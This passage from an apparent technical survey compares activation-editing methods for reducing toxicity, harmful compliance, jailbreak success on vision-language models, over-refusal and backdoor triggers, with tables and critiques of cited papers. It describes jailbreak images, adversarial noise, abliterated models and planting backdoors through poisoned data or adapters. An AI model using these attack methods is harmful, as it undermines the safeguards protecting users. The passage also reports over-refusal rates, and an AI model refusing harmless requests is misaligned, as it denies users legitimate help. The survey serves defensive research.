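| GPT-2 Medium | 48.00 | 36.36 | 26.83 | 29.70 | 32.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.45 | 36.42 | 30.40 | 7.49 | 7.99 |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.45 | 23.96 | 26.03 | 8.22 | 8.83 |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.47 | 45.31 | 43.49 | 14.67 | 13.83 |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.31 | 43.67 | 37.36 | 13.24 | 14.53 |

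ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO on every model except Mistral-SFT, a version of Mistral fine-tuned on conversations. The reduction varied widely, from 44% on GPT-2 to only 6% on OPT. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks changed by at most 0.64 points on the four larger models.

### What the pairing contributes

The pairs behind these results are only loosely matched. Other researchers had made them by taking the opening of a clean text and having a language model write a toxic continuation. In one pair, the clean text is about netball associations adopting a policy on investigating scandals. The supposedly toxic text is about them calling off a tournament, and is not toxic. The differences between such texts reflect context as well as toxicity, which may be why GPT-2's third and fourth singular vectors seemed to represent topics.

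Poor matching harms the SVD much more than it harms the mean difference. The mean of the paired differences equals the average toxic activation minus the average clean one, so on a fixed set of texts it doesn't depend on which text is paired with which. The pairing does affect the SVD. Suppose we swap the clean partners of pairs 1 and 2 in the example above, and those of pairs 3 and 4. After we remove the common part, the differences are (0, 3, 9), (0, 3, −9), (0, 3, 5) and (0, 3, −5). Their mean is still (0, 3, 0), but the squares now add up to 36 along the toxic axis and 212 along the context axis. The first singular vector is therefore the context direction, and collecting more badly matched pairs would not change that.

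Matched pairs of texts can give a more precise estimate of the mean difference than two independent samples. Suppose context varies along some direction with a standard deviation of 10, other noise has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 100 texts of each kind. With matched pairs, the context cancels and the standard error of the mean difference is √(2/100), or about 0.14. With independent samples, it is √(2 × 101/100), or about 1.42. To get the same precision without pairing, a researcher would need about 100 times as many texts.

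Swapping the toxic and clean labels in some pairs harms the mean difference but not the SVD, the reverse of the effect of poor matching. A swapped pair's difference changes sign, but the SVD depends on D only through DᵀD, where the sign of a row cancels. With half the labels swapped, the mean difference would be close to zero, but ProFS reduced toxicity on GPT-2 about as well as it did with correct labels. The model trained with DPO became more toxic as the share of wrong labels rose.

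Because of the same property, ProFS cannot distinguish the toxic end of a direction from the clean end. If every label were reversed, it would find nearly the same subspace and make nearly the same edit. It removes whatever separates toxic text from clean text, including anything found only in the clean text.

### Using the gradients of toxic words

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, object that differences between average activations may predict toxicity without causing it. Their method removes a subspace from live activations, with the same formula as projection removal, but finds that subspace from gradients instead of contrastive pairs. It therefore only resembles the recipe. The steps are:

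1. The model continues 2,000 toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.
2. A classifier scores each continuation, then scores it again with each token removed in turn. A token counts as toxic if removing it lowers the score by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. For each toxic token, the software computes the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the final layer's activation, which is the direction in which a small change would make the token more likely.
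4. The gradients, each rescaled to length one, become the rows of a matrix, and an SVD of the matrix gives the basis.

The gradient has a simple form if the last step from activation to token scores is a matrix multiplication, as Singh and colleagues assume in their analysis. Let w_y be the vector by which the model scores token y, and p_v the probability it gives to each token v. The gradient for y is then

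w_y − Σ p_v w_v

or the toxic word's own vector minus the average vector of the words the model expected. The subspace therefore consists mostly of directions that distinguish toxic words from their alternatives. Removing it from the final activation works somewhat like a soft list of banned words. The edit comes too late to change the plan of a sentence, but it can change the next word. One of the paper's examples fits this reading. After the opening "So, I'm starting to think she's full", the unedited model completed the vulgar phrase, while the edited one wrote "of it" and moved on to experts and the economy.

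Singh and colleagues removed 1,024 directions at partial strength: α was 0.5 for Mistral, 0.6 for Mistral-SFT, 0.3 for GPT-J and 0.1 for GPT-2 Medium. They also tested ProFS, which they call DETOX:

| Model | Toxicity: unedited | Gradient subspace | ProFS | Perplexity: unedited | Gradient subspace | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.39 | 31.39 | 34.78 | 7.71 | 9.19 | 8.94 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | 39.29 | 25.94 | 28.73 | 8.96 | 12.18 | 10.52 |
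| GPT-J-6B | 50.89 | 36.21 | 42.33 | 13.35 | 15.31 | 16.01 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 54.25 | 53.93 | 24.49 | 30.01 | 30.16 | 33.46 |

On the three larger models, the new method reduced toxicity by 29% to 38%, more than ProFS did. Perplexity rose by 15% on GPT-J, 19% on Mistral and 36% on Mistral-SFT in the results table, contrary to the paper's conclusion that it did not increase. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by less than half a point on every model. These benchmarks involve choosing among a few answers, so they could miss damage to longer writing. The experiments don't measure refusals, but doing so would make little sense for models that only continue a text. If any of the 2,000 calibration prompts also belong to the challenge subset, the reported reductions in toxicity will be somewhat overstated.

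The method failed on GPT-2 Medium, probably because it shrank every direction equally. The model's activations have exactly 1,024 numbers, so 1,024 perpendicular directions span the whole space. Removing a tenth of every direction multiplies the activation by 0.9, which cannot single out toxicity. Singh and colleagues attribute the failure to the model being too small to represent toxicity separately, but this is unlikely because ProFS more than halved the same model's toxicity by removing two directions. On Mistral and GPT-J, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the edit acts on a quarter of the space. This is much less selective than the low-rank edits used for invented objects, which probably explains why the method could not be used at full strength. On Mistral, perplexity rose sharply once α passed about 0.7.

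The effects of the two methods seem to overlap only partly. Applying the gradient edit on top of ProFS, with α at 0.2, reduced Mistral's toxicity from 34.78% to 29.68% and raised its perplexity only from 8.94 to 9.23. The stronger gradient edit alone left toxicity slightly higher, at almost the same perplexity. Either setup adds about 3% to the time per token on Mistral.

### Whitening harmful and harmless answers

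Blocking toxic words does little to prevent harmful answers written in calm language, such as an accurate guide to identity theft. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (Belo, Soares and Guimaraes, 2025) addresses harmful answers with a method called CALM. The goal is to make the model's reply to a harmful request as harmless as possible, rather than to make the model refuse.

Calibration uses 4,000 harmful requests, each with one answer that complies and one that declines, together with ordinary answers to everyday requests. For each answer, the software averages the final layer's activations over the tokens. It then goes through these steps:

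1. Whiten all the averages, as LEACE does, so that every direction has the same variance.
2. Remove the average ordinary answer from the harmful and the harmless answers, a step borrowed from ProFS.
3. Compute one SVD for the harmful answers and another for the harmless ones, and keep the first K directions of each.
4. Learn a rotation that lines up these 2K directions with separate coordinate axes.
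5. For each new token, whiten and rotate the live activation, set the K harmful coordinates to zero, and undo the rotation and the whitening.

Whitening helps here because the largest variations among harmful answers, such as length or style, are probably also large among all answers. Dividing by the overall variation makes directions that are unusual in harmful answers stand out.

CALM departs from the recipe in two ways. First, it collects matched answers but never subtracts them, so a topic that both answers share, such as explosives, does not cancel out. A direction for that topic could end up in the harmful basis even though the model also needs it for harmless answers. The rotation may limit this, because it has to place the harmful and harmless directions on different axes. Second, CALM learns the rotation by iterative optimisation, which took 29 minutes for Llama 3 on an old graphics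 card. This is a form of training, although it doesn't change the language model or compute gradients through it.

Belo and colleagues also tested a version without the rotation, which is closer to ordinary projection removal in the whitened space. On Phi-3 Instruct, a small model from Microsoft, it worked about as well as the full method. But on the Llama 3 base model, removing five directions raised the perplexity of harmless answers to 72 without the rotation, compared with 5.9 with it, which suggests that whitening alone is not reliable enough.

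The main experiment compares the perplexity of the declining ("safe") and complying ("unsafe") answers. A good edit makes unsafe answers less likely without doing the same to safe ones. The last column gives the percentage of requests for which the unsafe answer is more likely than the safe one. Each row for an edited model uses the number of directions that gave the lowest percentage. "Abliterated" models have had a refusal direction removed from their weights, so they comply with almost any request.

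| Model | Version | Perplexity, safe | Perplexity, unsafe | Unsafe answer more likely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | Unedited | 5.25 | 3.92 | 77.88 |
| | ProFS | 10.41 | 9.88 | 58.48 |
| | CALM | 10.55 | 12.87 | 44.65 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Unedited | 3.90 | 5.85 | 22.42 |
| | ProFS | 3.91 | 5.84 | 22.32 |
| | CALM | 4.17 | 6.57 | 20.10 |
| Llama 3 8B abliterated | Unedited | 5.47 | 6.03 | 46.16 |
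| | ProFS | 6.05 | 8.68 | 28.08 |
| | CALM | 5.45 | 6.77 | 36.77 |
| Phi-3 Instruct | Unedited | 2.27 | 5.16 | 4.85 |
| | ProFS | 3.47 | 16.34 | 0.81 |
| | CALM | 2.61 | 9.72 | 2.32 |

Neither method is consistently better. CALM helps the Llama base model most, but it also doubles the perplexity of safe answers. On Llama 3 Instruct, which someone might deploy, ProFS has no effect and CALM has very little. The percentage in the last column can also be misleading. On Gemma 2 Instruct, it fell from 12.12% to 1.92% when CALM removed five harmful directions, but the perplexity of safe answers rose above 150. The model was no longer fluent and merely assigned unsafe answers an even lower probability.

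Belo and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 70B judge newly written answers to four sets of harmful prompts. On 500 harmful instructions, CALM increased the number of harmless replies from 26 to 103 for the abliterated Llama 3 but reduced it from 166 to 150 for Phi-3 Instruct. They report that CALM beat the unedited model in 23 of 32 comparisons across eight models and the four sets of prompts. That total favors CALM because it appears to use the better of two CALM settings for each comparison. For instance, it includes four wins out of four for CALM on Llama 3 Instruct, although neither setting won on all four sets. The judge's standards are also puzzling, because it rated only 4 of 500 replies from the unedited Llama 3 Instruct as harmless, even though that model was trained to refuse such instructions. Belo and colleagues advise caution about these counts.

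The experiments measure fluency only by the perplexity of safe answers to harmful requests. They don't include everyday questions, so they don't measure accuracy on harmless requests or how often the model refuses them. Generating answers with Llama 3 took about 3% longer.

The rotated axes make the edit easier to inspect. The researchers read the answers that lay furthest along each axis in Gemma 2 9B and gave the axes labels such as "Violent Crime Plans". One harmful axis had bomb-making at its negative end and identity theft at its positive end. Zeroing the coordinate removes both, which suits this purpose, but another axis could have a harmful topic at one end and a useful one at the other, and zeroing it would remove the useful topic too.

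### Comparing harmful variance with ordinary variance

Attackers can exploit a model that accepts images by writing a forbidden request inside a picture or adding faint noise optimised to provoke a harmful answer. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called CARE for such models. CARE uses one set of activations from successful attacks and another from ordinary MSCOCO photographs that produced safe answers, rather than contrastive pairs. It uses a similarity score between tokens to select the most relevant eighth of the image and text tokens, and computes separate bases for images and text.

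To find directions that are unusual in the attacks, CARE computes the covariance matrix of each set, C_m for malicious inputs and C_b for benign ones, and solves

C_m u = λ C_b u

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ and rearranging gives

λ = (uᵀC_m u) / (uᵀC_b u)

so λ is the variance of malicious activations along u divided by the variance of benign activations along u. The solution with the largest λ maximises this ratio over all directions.

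Suppose there are only two directions, and the activations vary independently along them:

| Direction | Harmful variance | Benign variance | Ratio λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 20 |

An SVD of the centred harmful activations would select A, because they vary more along A than along B (10 against 2). But A varies just as much in ordinary use, so it probably represents something else, perhaps the subject or the style. The generalised method selects B, along which harmless inputs hardly vary. Removing B therefore affects benign inputs little, at least as measured by variance.

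CARE gets the same result by whitening with the benign covariance and then running an ordinary eigendecomposition. In the example, whitening divides the variances by 10 and 0.1, leaving harmful variances of 1 for A and 20 for B. Whitening with the pooled covariance of two equally large sets would change each λ to 2λ/(1 + λ), which is 1 for A and about 1.9 for B, but would keep the directions and their order. CALM whitens with all its answers, so it relies on a similar comparison, although it does not centre each set separately.

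The ratio has weaknesses that a contrastive SVD doesn't share. CARE subtracts each set's own mean before computing the covariances, so the difference between the means doesn't affect which directions it chooses. If every harmful activation lay near 5 along some axis and every benign one near 0, with the same spread around each, the axis would separate the sets perfectly and still get a λ of 1. The ratio also doesn't reflect the absolute size of the variances. A direction with a harmful variance of 0.02 and a benign variance of 0.001 scores 20, the same as B, although it might be sampling noise.

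The projection has another problem. The solutions satisfy uᵀC_b u = 1, which does not give them length one. For direction B, u has length √10, so I − uuᵀ turns a component x into x − 10x = −9x. Taken literally, the paper's formula for the edit would reverse the harmful component and make it nine times as large. An implementation would have to convert the basis to perpendicular unit vectors first. The paper's theoretical guarantee also fails. Under it, the edit reduces a squared length to at most 1 − λ times its original value, where λ is the smallest ratio among the removed directions. If λ were 20, the squared length would have to be negative, which is impossible.

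At inference, CARE removes 256 directions for each kind of input from the feed-forward output of middle layers and adds back a benign component, much as Marshall and colleagues restored a neutral average. It then blends the image-based and text-based results, giving more weight to whichever edit changes the activation more. Calibration needs no training or gradients, except the gradients used to make the attack images. Fu and colleagues chose these layers by blocking layers in turn. Attacks succeeded more often when they blocked layers 12–14 of Qwen2.5-VL or layers 16–18 of LLaVA-OneVision, which suggests these layers help the models recognise harm.

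The percentages below show how often attacks on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded. JailbreakV and MM-SafetyBench are collections of harmful prompts, most of them with images, and the last two columns use optimised noise:

| Edit | JailbreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Noise provoking toxic text | Noise provoking harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.00 | 36.29 | 61.11 | 73.18 |
| Random directions | 22.30 | 36.10 | 64.35 | 73.10 |
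| Text basis only | 10.71 | 26.73 | 46.13 | 30.17 |
| Image basis only | 14.30 | 17.46 | 15.51 | 27.45 |
| Both | 6.55 | 8.72 | 4.60 | 10.68 |

Random directions made almost no difference, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the improvement. The text basis matters more on JailbreakV, while the image basis matters more against noise that provokes toxic text. The results for LLaVA-OneVision are similar but less certain, because the paper gives the model's unedited rate on JailbreakV as 45.71% in one table and 22.03% in another. The edited rate of 7.03% is therefore a reduction of either 85% or 68%.

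Accuracy on harmless questions fell slightly. On MM-Vet, a test with open-ended questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL lost 5.73% and LLaVA-OneVision lost 3.16%. Qwen2.5-VL lost about 1% on the multiple-choice MMBench. The samples had only 100 and 200 questions, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance. These benchmarks measure whether answers are right, so a model could keep its score while refusing more harmless requests of other kinds.

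The choice of benign images may matter more than these averages. Attack images often contain written text or strange noise, while MSCOCO contains everyday photographs. A basis computed from the two sets could represent "unusual image" as well as "harmful request". The method might then edit activations more strongly for a question about a screenshot or a scanned letter than for one about a photograph of a dog. Using benign images that contain harmless text or noise would help separate the two.

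### Sparing harmless requests

All these methods apply a fixed edit to every request, although most requests to a deployed model are harmless. Any increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text is a loss of quality with no gain in safety. Lowering α reduces this loss but also leaves more harmful output.

Singh and colleagues tested applying the edit only when a logistic classifier, trained on final-layer activations, predicted that the next token would be toxic. On Mistral, toxicity fell to 28.60% with a perplexity of 8.58, compared with 31.39% and 9.19 when the edit was always on. This let them use a stronger edit while doing less damage to clean text. However, the method depends on a trained classifier, and any harmful text the classifier misses is left unchanged.

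AlphaSteer, a learned form of additive steering, makes the size of the edit depend on the activation without a separate switch. It replaces h by h + sΔh, where s is the strength and Δ is a matrix. Two requirements determine Δ:

- For benign activations, Δh should be close to zero.
- For activations from harmful requests, Δh should be close to a fixed refusal direction.

To meet the first requirement, the method finds the directions in which benign activations have almost no component and allows Δ to respond only to those. It then uses least squares to choose the Δ that best meets the second requirement. AlphaSteer falls outside the recipe both because it learns a matrix from labelled requests and because it adds to the activations.

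Suppose benign activations vary along the first two of three axes but stay near zero on the third, while harmful requests have a value of about 2 there. If the refusal direction is (4, 0, 0), a suitable Δ reads the third number, halves it, and adds that multiple of (4, 0, 0). With s = 1:

- a benign activation (3, 1, 0) stays the same
- a harmful one, (3, 1, 2), becomes (7, 1, 2)
- a borderline one, (3, 1, 0.2), becomes (3.4, 1, 0.2).

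Projection removal has the same form, with sΔ = −αVVᵀ, but it has to detect a behaviour and change the activation along the same directions. If the behaviour lies along the first axis, removing it turns the harmless (3, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0). AlphaSteer can detect harm along an axis that benign requests don't use and act along a different axis that they do use. Generalised eigenvectors partly solve this problem by favouring directions with little benign variance, but CARE still has to act along the directions it finds.

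AlphaSteer protects only activations that resemble the benign ones in its calibration set. A harmless request that looks dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, may produce an activation with a component along the axis that signals harm, which would push the model towards a refusal. Adding such requests to the benign examples helps only if their activations differ from those of harmful requests. The result therefore depends on the model as well as the method, because the model may or may not have directions for safety-related behaviour that are separate from those that ordinary answers need.

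## Reducing unnecessary refusals with a single direction

Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as "how do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. Researchers call this *false refusal* or over-refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which models refused 12.2% of requests. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them.

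False refusals are a reliability problem, but fixing them can affect safety. An edit has to make the model answer the question about killing the Python process without making it answer a question about killing a person.

### Two directions that overlap

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, used rank-one removal for this. They collected three sets of 128 requests:

- harmful requests from public safety tests
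- ordinary harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions
- "pseudo-harmful" requests from OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models often refuse.

They kept a harmful or pseudo-harmful request only if the model was more likely than not to begin its answer with a refusal word such as "Sorry". No request has a matched partner, so these sets are not contrastive pairs, and the method uses mean differences instead of an SVD. It computes two at each layer, for each of the template tokens between the request and the answer:

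- t = average harmful activation − average harmless activation
- f = average pseudo-harmful activation − average harmless activation

The direction t represents justified refusals, and f represents false ones. The two directions overlap, probably because harmful and pseudo-harmful requests differ from ordinary ones in many of the same ways. Both kinds of request use alarming words, and the filter ensures that the model is about to refuse both. Subtracting the same harmless average leaves these shared features in both directions.

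Because of this overlap, removing f can also weaken justified refusals. When Wang and colleagues removed it from Llama 2 7B, the model answered all the OR-Bench-Hard test requests, up from 14.8%, but the share of harmful requests it answered also rose, from 2.3% to 46.1%. Any test of the method therefore has to include harmful requests.

### Taking one direction out of the other

The remedy is to subtract from f whatever part of it lies along t, and remove only the rest. With t rescaled to length one, the new direction is

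f⊥ = f − (f·t)t

Suppose t = (1, 0) and f = (0.6, 0.8). Then f·t = 0.6, so f⊥ = (0.6, 0.8) − (0.6, 0) = (0, 0.8). Removing the f⊥ direction from an activation sets its second component to zero and leaves its first, the component along t, unchanged.

To see how this could affect refusals, suppose the later layers refuse whenever the two numbers add up to more than 4:

| Request | Unedited | After removing f | After removing f⊥ |
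|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmful | (3, 4), refused | (0, 0), answered | (3, 0), answered |
| Harmful | (5, 0), refused | (3.2, −2.4), answered | (5, 0), refused |

Removing f⊥ gives the right result for both requests, but it is a weaker edit. A harmless request at (4.5, 2) would move to (4.5, 0), and the model would still refuse it. The same trade-off appeared in Llama 2 7B. Removing f⊥ instead of f kept the share of harmful requests answered at 3.1%, but the model answered only 65.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests.

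Wang and colleagues make the trade-off adjustable by subtracting only a fraction λ of the overlap, which gives the direction f − λ(f·t)t. With λ = 0.8 in the toy model, the harmless request at (4.5, 2) moves to about (4.1, −0.6), and the model answers it. The harmful request moves to about (4.9, −0.7), just above the threshold, so the model still refuses it.

One of the paper's examples is a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. With λ = 1, Llama 2 7B refused because the practice was not "safe or hygienic". With λ = 0.8 it began to help but warned that the cut could harm the fish's health, and with λ = 0.6 it gave plain instructions. Compliance with harmful requests also rises as λ falls, so Wang and colleagues suggest keeping λ between 0.8 and 1 for three of the models they plotted. They found that Llama 2 13B tolerated lower values.

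### Why the protection is local

The calculation guarantees only that the subtraction itself leaves the component along t unchanged at the layer where the method computed t and f. Wang and colleagues remove the same f⊥ at every layer and token. At other layers, justified refusals may lie along a somewhat different direction that overlaps with f⊥.

Later layers can also mix the two components. Suppose the next layer adds half of the second number to the first. An unedited activation of (5, 2) becomes (6, 2), while the edited one, (5, 0), stays the same. The component along t is then 5 instead of 6, even though the edit itself did not change it.

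Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed this kind of interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They took a refusal direction based on a mean difference and used gradients to find a second one perpendicular to it. Removing either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*, which requires that removing one direction not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer. Adding this condition to the search produced directions that barely affected each other, but the search requires training, and taking mean differences alone does not ensure this independence.

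### Results on five models

Wang and colleagues chose f⊥ by testing candidates from every layer on 32 further pseudo-harmful requests. They discarded any candidate that changed the model's first-token probabilities too much, which helps protect general ability. The table gives the percentage of requests answered before and after the edit, with full orthogonalisation (λ = 1). Higher is better on the first three tests, which contain harmless requests, and lower is better on the last two, which contain harmful ones.

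| Model | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest, hard subset | OKTest | JailbreakBench | Other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 61 → 66 | 5 → 5 | 3.2 → 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 96 → 95 | 4 → 6 | 3.1 → 6.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 59 → 65 | 3 → 5 | 1.6 → 5.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 67 → 68 | 2 → 4 | 1.6 → 2.3 |
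| Llama 2 70B | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 67 → 66 | 5 → 5 | 2.3 → 0.8 |

The improvement is largest on OR-Bench-Hard, which also supplied the calibration requests. Compliance also improves on XSTest, a set of hand-written prompts, though the gain varies widely between models, and it hardly improves on OKTest. The XSTest subset contains 66 prompts that Llama 2 7B was especially likely to refuse, which partly explains that model's low starting score. The paper reports Llama 2 7B's compliance rate after the edit as 42.4% in one place and 57.6% in another. These add up to 100%, so one of them may be a refusal rate entered as a compliance rate.

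The edited models still refused at least 93.9% of harmful requests. Compliance with these requests rose in six of the ten comparisons and fell in two. The changes are small, and with 100 or 128 requests per test, chance could explain any one of them. For Llama 2 7B, the rise from 1.6% to 5.4% is about five more answers. Even so, the pattern suggests that some edited models refuse slightly fewer harmful requests.

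General ability barely changed. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by at most 0.2.

Wang and colleagues also compared their edit with SCANS, which uses a classifier to decide when to apply additive steering. On the full XSTest set, Llama 2 7B answered 91.8% of safe prompts and 6.5% of unsafe ones with SCANS. With f⊥ removed, it answered 85.2% of safe prompts and none of the unsafe ones. MMLU accuracy was 40.5% with SCANS and 47.2% with f⊥ removed. The SCANS figures come from the SCANS paper, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

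Wang and colleagues then tried adding t while removing f⊥, hoping to strengthen justified refusals. The model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones, and it did worse on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 45.3 to 64.6 at one setting. The researchers attribute the gain to the model declining to answer more often, which raises scores on TruthfulQA.

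### Later attempts to reduce false refusals

Several later papers found it hard to reduce false refusals without also reducing justified ones. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested methods that do not remove a subspace, such as rephrasing a prompt or telling the model to ignore a particular word. On four Llama models, every method made the model answer more unsafe prompts as well as more safe ones. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that activation steering somewhat reduced false refusals in models that accept audio, but could also reduce justified ones.

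Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that false refusals depend on the task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". The average direction for false refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the one for justified refusals at layer 17, and it varied between tasks. They compared the removal of a single general refusal direction with a steering method that adapts to the task:

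| Edit | False refusals | Justified refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One general direction | 55% → 25% | 65% → 20% |
| Adapted to the task | 55% → 0% | 65% → 30% |

The adapted method did better on both measures, but it still removed more than half of the justified refusals. The comparison doesn't test f⊥, because it used the justified-refusal direction as the general direction without removing any overlap. A cosine of 0.41 means that about 17% of the false-refusal direction's squared length lies along the justified-refusal direction, so orthogonalising would leave about 83%. The evidence on false refusals is also narrow, because the main dataset had 48 of them, all from translation and sentiment analysis.

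Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, may need a different calibration. Wang and colleagues selected requests and directions by the probability that an answer begins with a refusal word, but in a reasoning model, whether the answer will be a refusal may be determined partway through the chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) therefore computes one direction at the end of the prompt and another averaged over the whole chain of thought.

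### Is one direction enough?

In October 2026, Wang, Miehling and colleagues compared subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction worked about as well as several. On Qwen, it made little difference whether they found the directions by SVD, PCA or clustering. On Llama, SVD and clustering worked but PCA did not, perhaps because PCA subtracts the mean difference before looking for directions.

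However, when the prompt told the model to refuse everything, including harmless questions, removing even five directions did not suppress the refusals in Llama. In Qwen, the edit made the text less coherent. Wang, Miehling and colleagues conclude that such refusals have a richer geometry.

Two features of the experiment could also explain the results. The activations for safety refusals came from the end of the request, but those for instructed refusals came from the end of a completed answer, well after the model had decided whether to refuse. The instruction also stays in the prompt, where layers outside the edited range can still attend to it. Neither kind of refusal in this study is a false refusal in the usual sense, so the results bear only indirectly on f⊥.

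In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including false refusals and refusals of incomplete questions. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding almost any of them made three models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The main difference was in how the refusals were worded. A direction from requests that treated the model as a person made it stress that it was not human, while one from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. However, the main results use steering so strong that the models refused nearly everything, which would hide smaller differences in how often each direction causes refusals.

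*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also finds distinct directions for refusals because the model lacks knowledge and refusals because a request is unsafe. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, and which one was added affected the reason the model gave.

One direction can therefore be enough to make a model refuse more or less often, even if refusal has several components. Reducing only false refusals is harder, because it requires a direction that justified refusals do not share. If justified refusals use several directions, protecting t alone may not protect the others. A developer could build a matrix T whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions, and remove f − TTᵀf instead of f⊥. Each extra protected direction can shorten what is left of f but never lengthen it, so protecting more kinds of justified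 refusal may mean correcting fewer false ones.

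## Suppressing hidden triggers and injected instructions

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*. The trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph or an odd phrase at the end of a request. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data, each containing the trigger and the answer they want. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

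Backdoors seem well suited to contrastive removal because anyone who knows the trigger can make a matched pair by adding it to a clean input. Researchers judge the result by the *attack success rate*, the percentage of triggered inputs for which the model does what the attacker wants, and *clean accuracy*, the percentage of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. They need both because an edit that ruined the model's general performance would also stop the attack.

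### Filtering triggers out of image classifiers

In *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) applied projection removal to image classifiers rather than language models. They used four convolutional networks and two vision transformers that sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Each attack used two to eight types of trigger, all leading to the same wrong class, and each trigger appeared in 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images.

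During calibration, the software computes each row of the difference matrix by subtracting the average final-layer activation of the clean images from that of one triggered image. Each row therefore contains the effect of the trigger plus whatever makes that photograph different from the average one. As with the loosely matched toxic texts, this unrelated variation can outweigh the trigger's effect in the SVD. Using matched pairs, with each photograph's own clean activation subtracted, would have cancelled this variation.

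The real data show signs of this mixing. On ResNet18, one of the convolutional networks, the first direction accounted for only 10.7% of the squared differences, and removing it left an attack success rate of about 50%:

| Directions removed | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Share of squared differences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25 | 94.21 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 94.12 | 51.4 |
| 18 | 1.15 | 94.04 | 62.2 |
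| 50 | 1.15 | 92.00 | 78.1 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 57.00 | 86.5 |

Chatterjee and colleagues chose the rank using the participation ratio, (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴, which estimates how many directions the differences effectively occupy. Five equal singular values give a ratio of 5, while singular values of 6 and 2 give about 1.2. They settled on 18 directions and a strength of 0.78, which leaves 22% of each activation's component in the subspace. They kept both settings for every other test but computed a new basis for each attack.

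Attacks succeeded 94.2% to 99.8% of the time before the edit and 2.07% of the time on average after it. Clean accuracy after the edit averaged 92.99%. According to the paper, the edit lowered clean accuracy by 1.24 points. Three defences that retrain the network did about as well. On ResNet18, their attack success rates were 1.90% to 3.20%, compared with 1.33% for the filter.

The accuracy figures warrant some caution. For ResNet18 with four triggers and 5% poisoning, clean accuracy after the edit was 94.04% on the validation images but 98.37% on the test images, a large gap for two samples of the same dataset. The average could also hide a larger drop in one class. Because every trigger leads to the same class, the removed directions probably include some features the network uses to recognise that class. If the whole 1.24-point loss fell on one of ten equally common classes, accuracy on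 that class would drop by 12.4 points.

The defender in these experiments has examples of the attack's own triggers, which Chatterjee and colleagues call "a strong, near-oracle assumption". To test the method without this assumption, they computed the basis from only four of the eight trigger types. Attack success was 0.85% on those four types (clean accuracy 92.35%) and 2.14% on the four unseen types (clean accuracy 91.20%).

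This is good transfer, but the test was fairly easy. The unseen triggers led to the same class as the seen ones, so they had to produce similar activations by the last layer. Two of the eight trigger types also put the same patch on the image at test time, so an "unseen" trigger could have been one that the basis already covered. Giving the unseen triggers a different target class would make the test harder.

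The results also provide little evidence about language models. The two vision transformers had the lowest clean accuracy, 87.5%, and Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that triggered and clean activations are harder to separate in attention-based networks.

### Editing a poisoned adapter

Many people customise a language model with a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that they can download from a public website. The adapter leaves an original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that an input x produces

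Wx + βBAx

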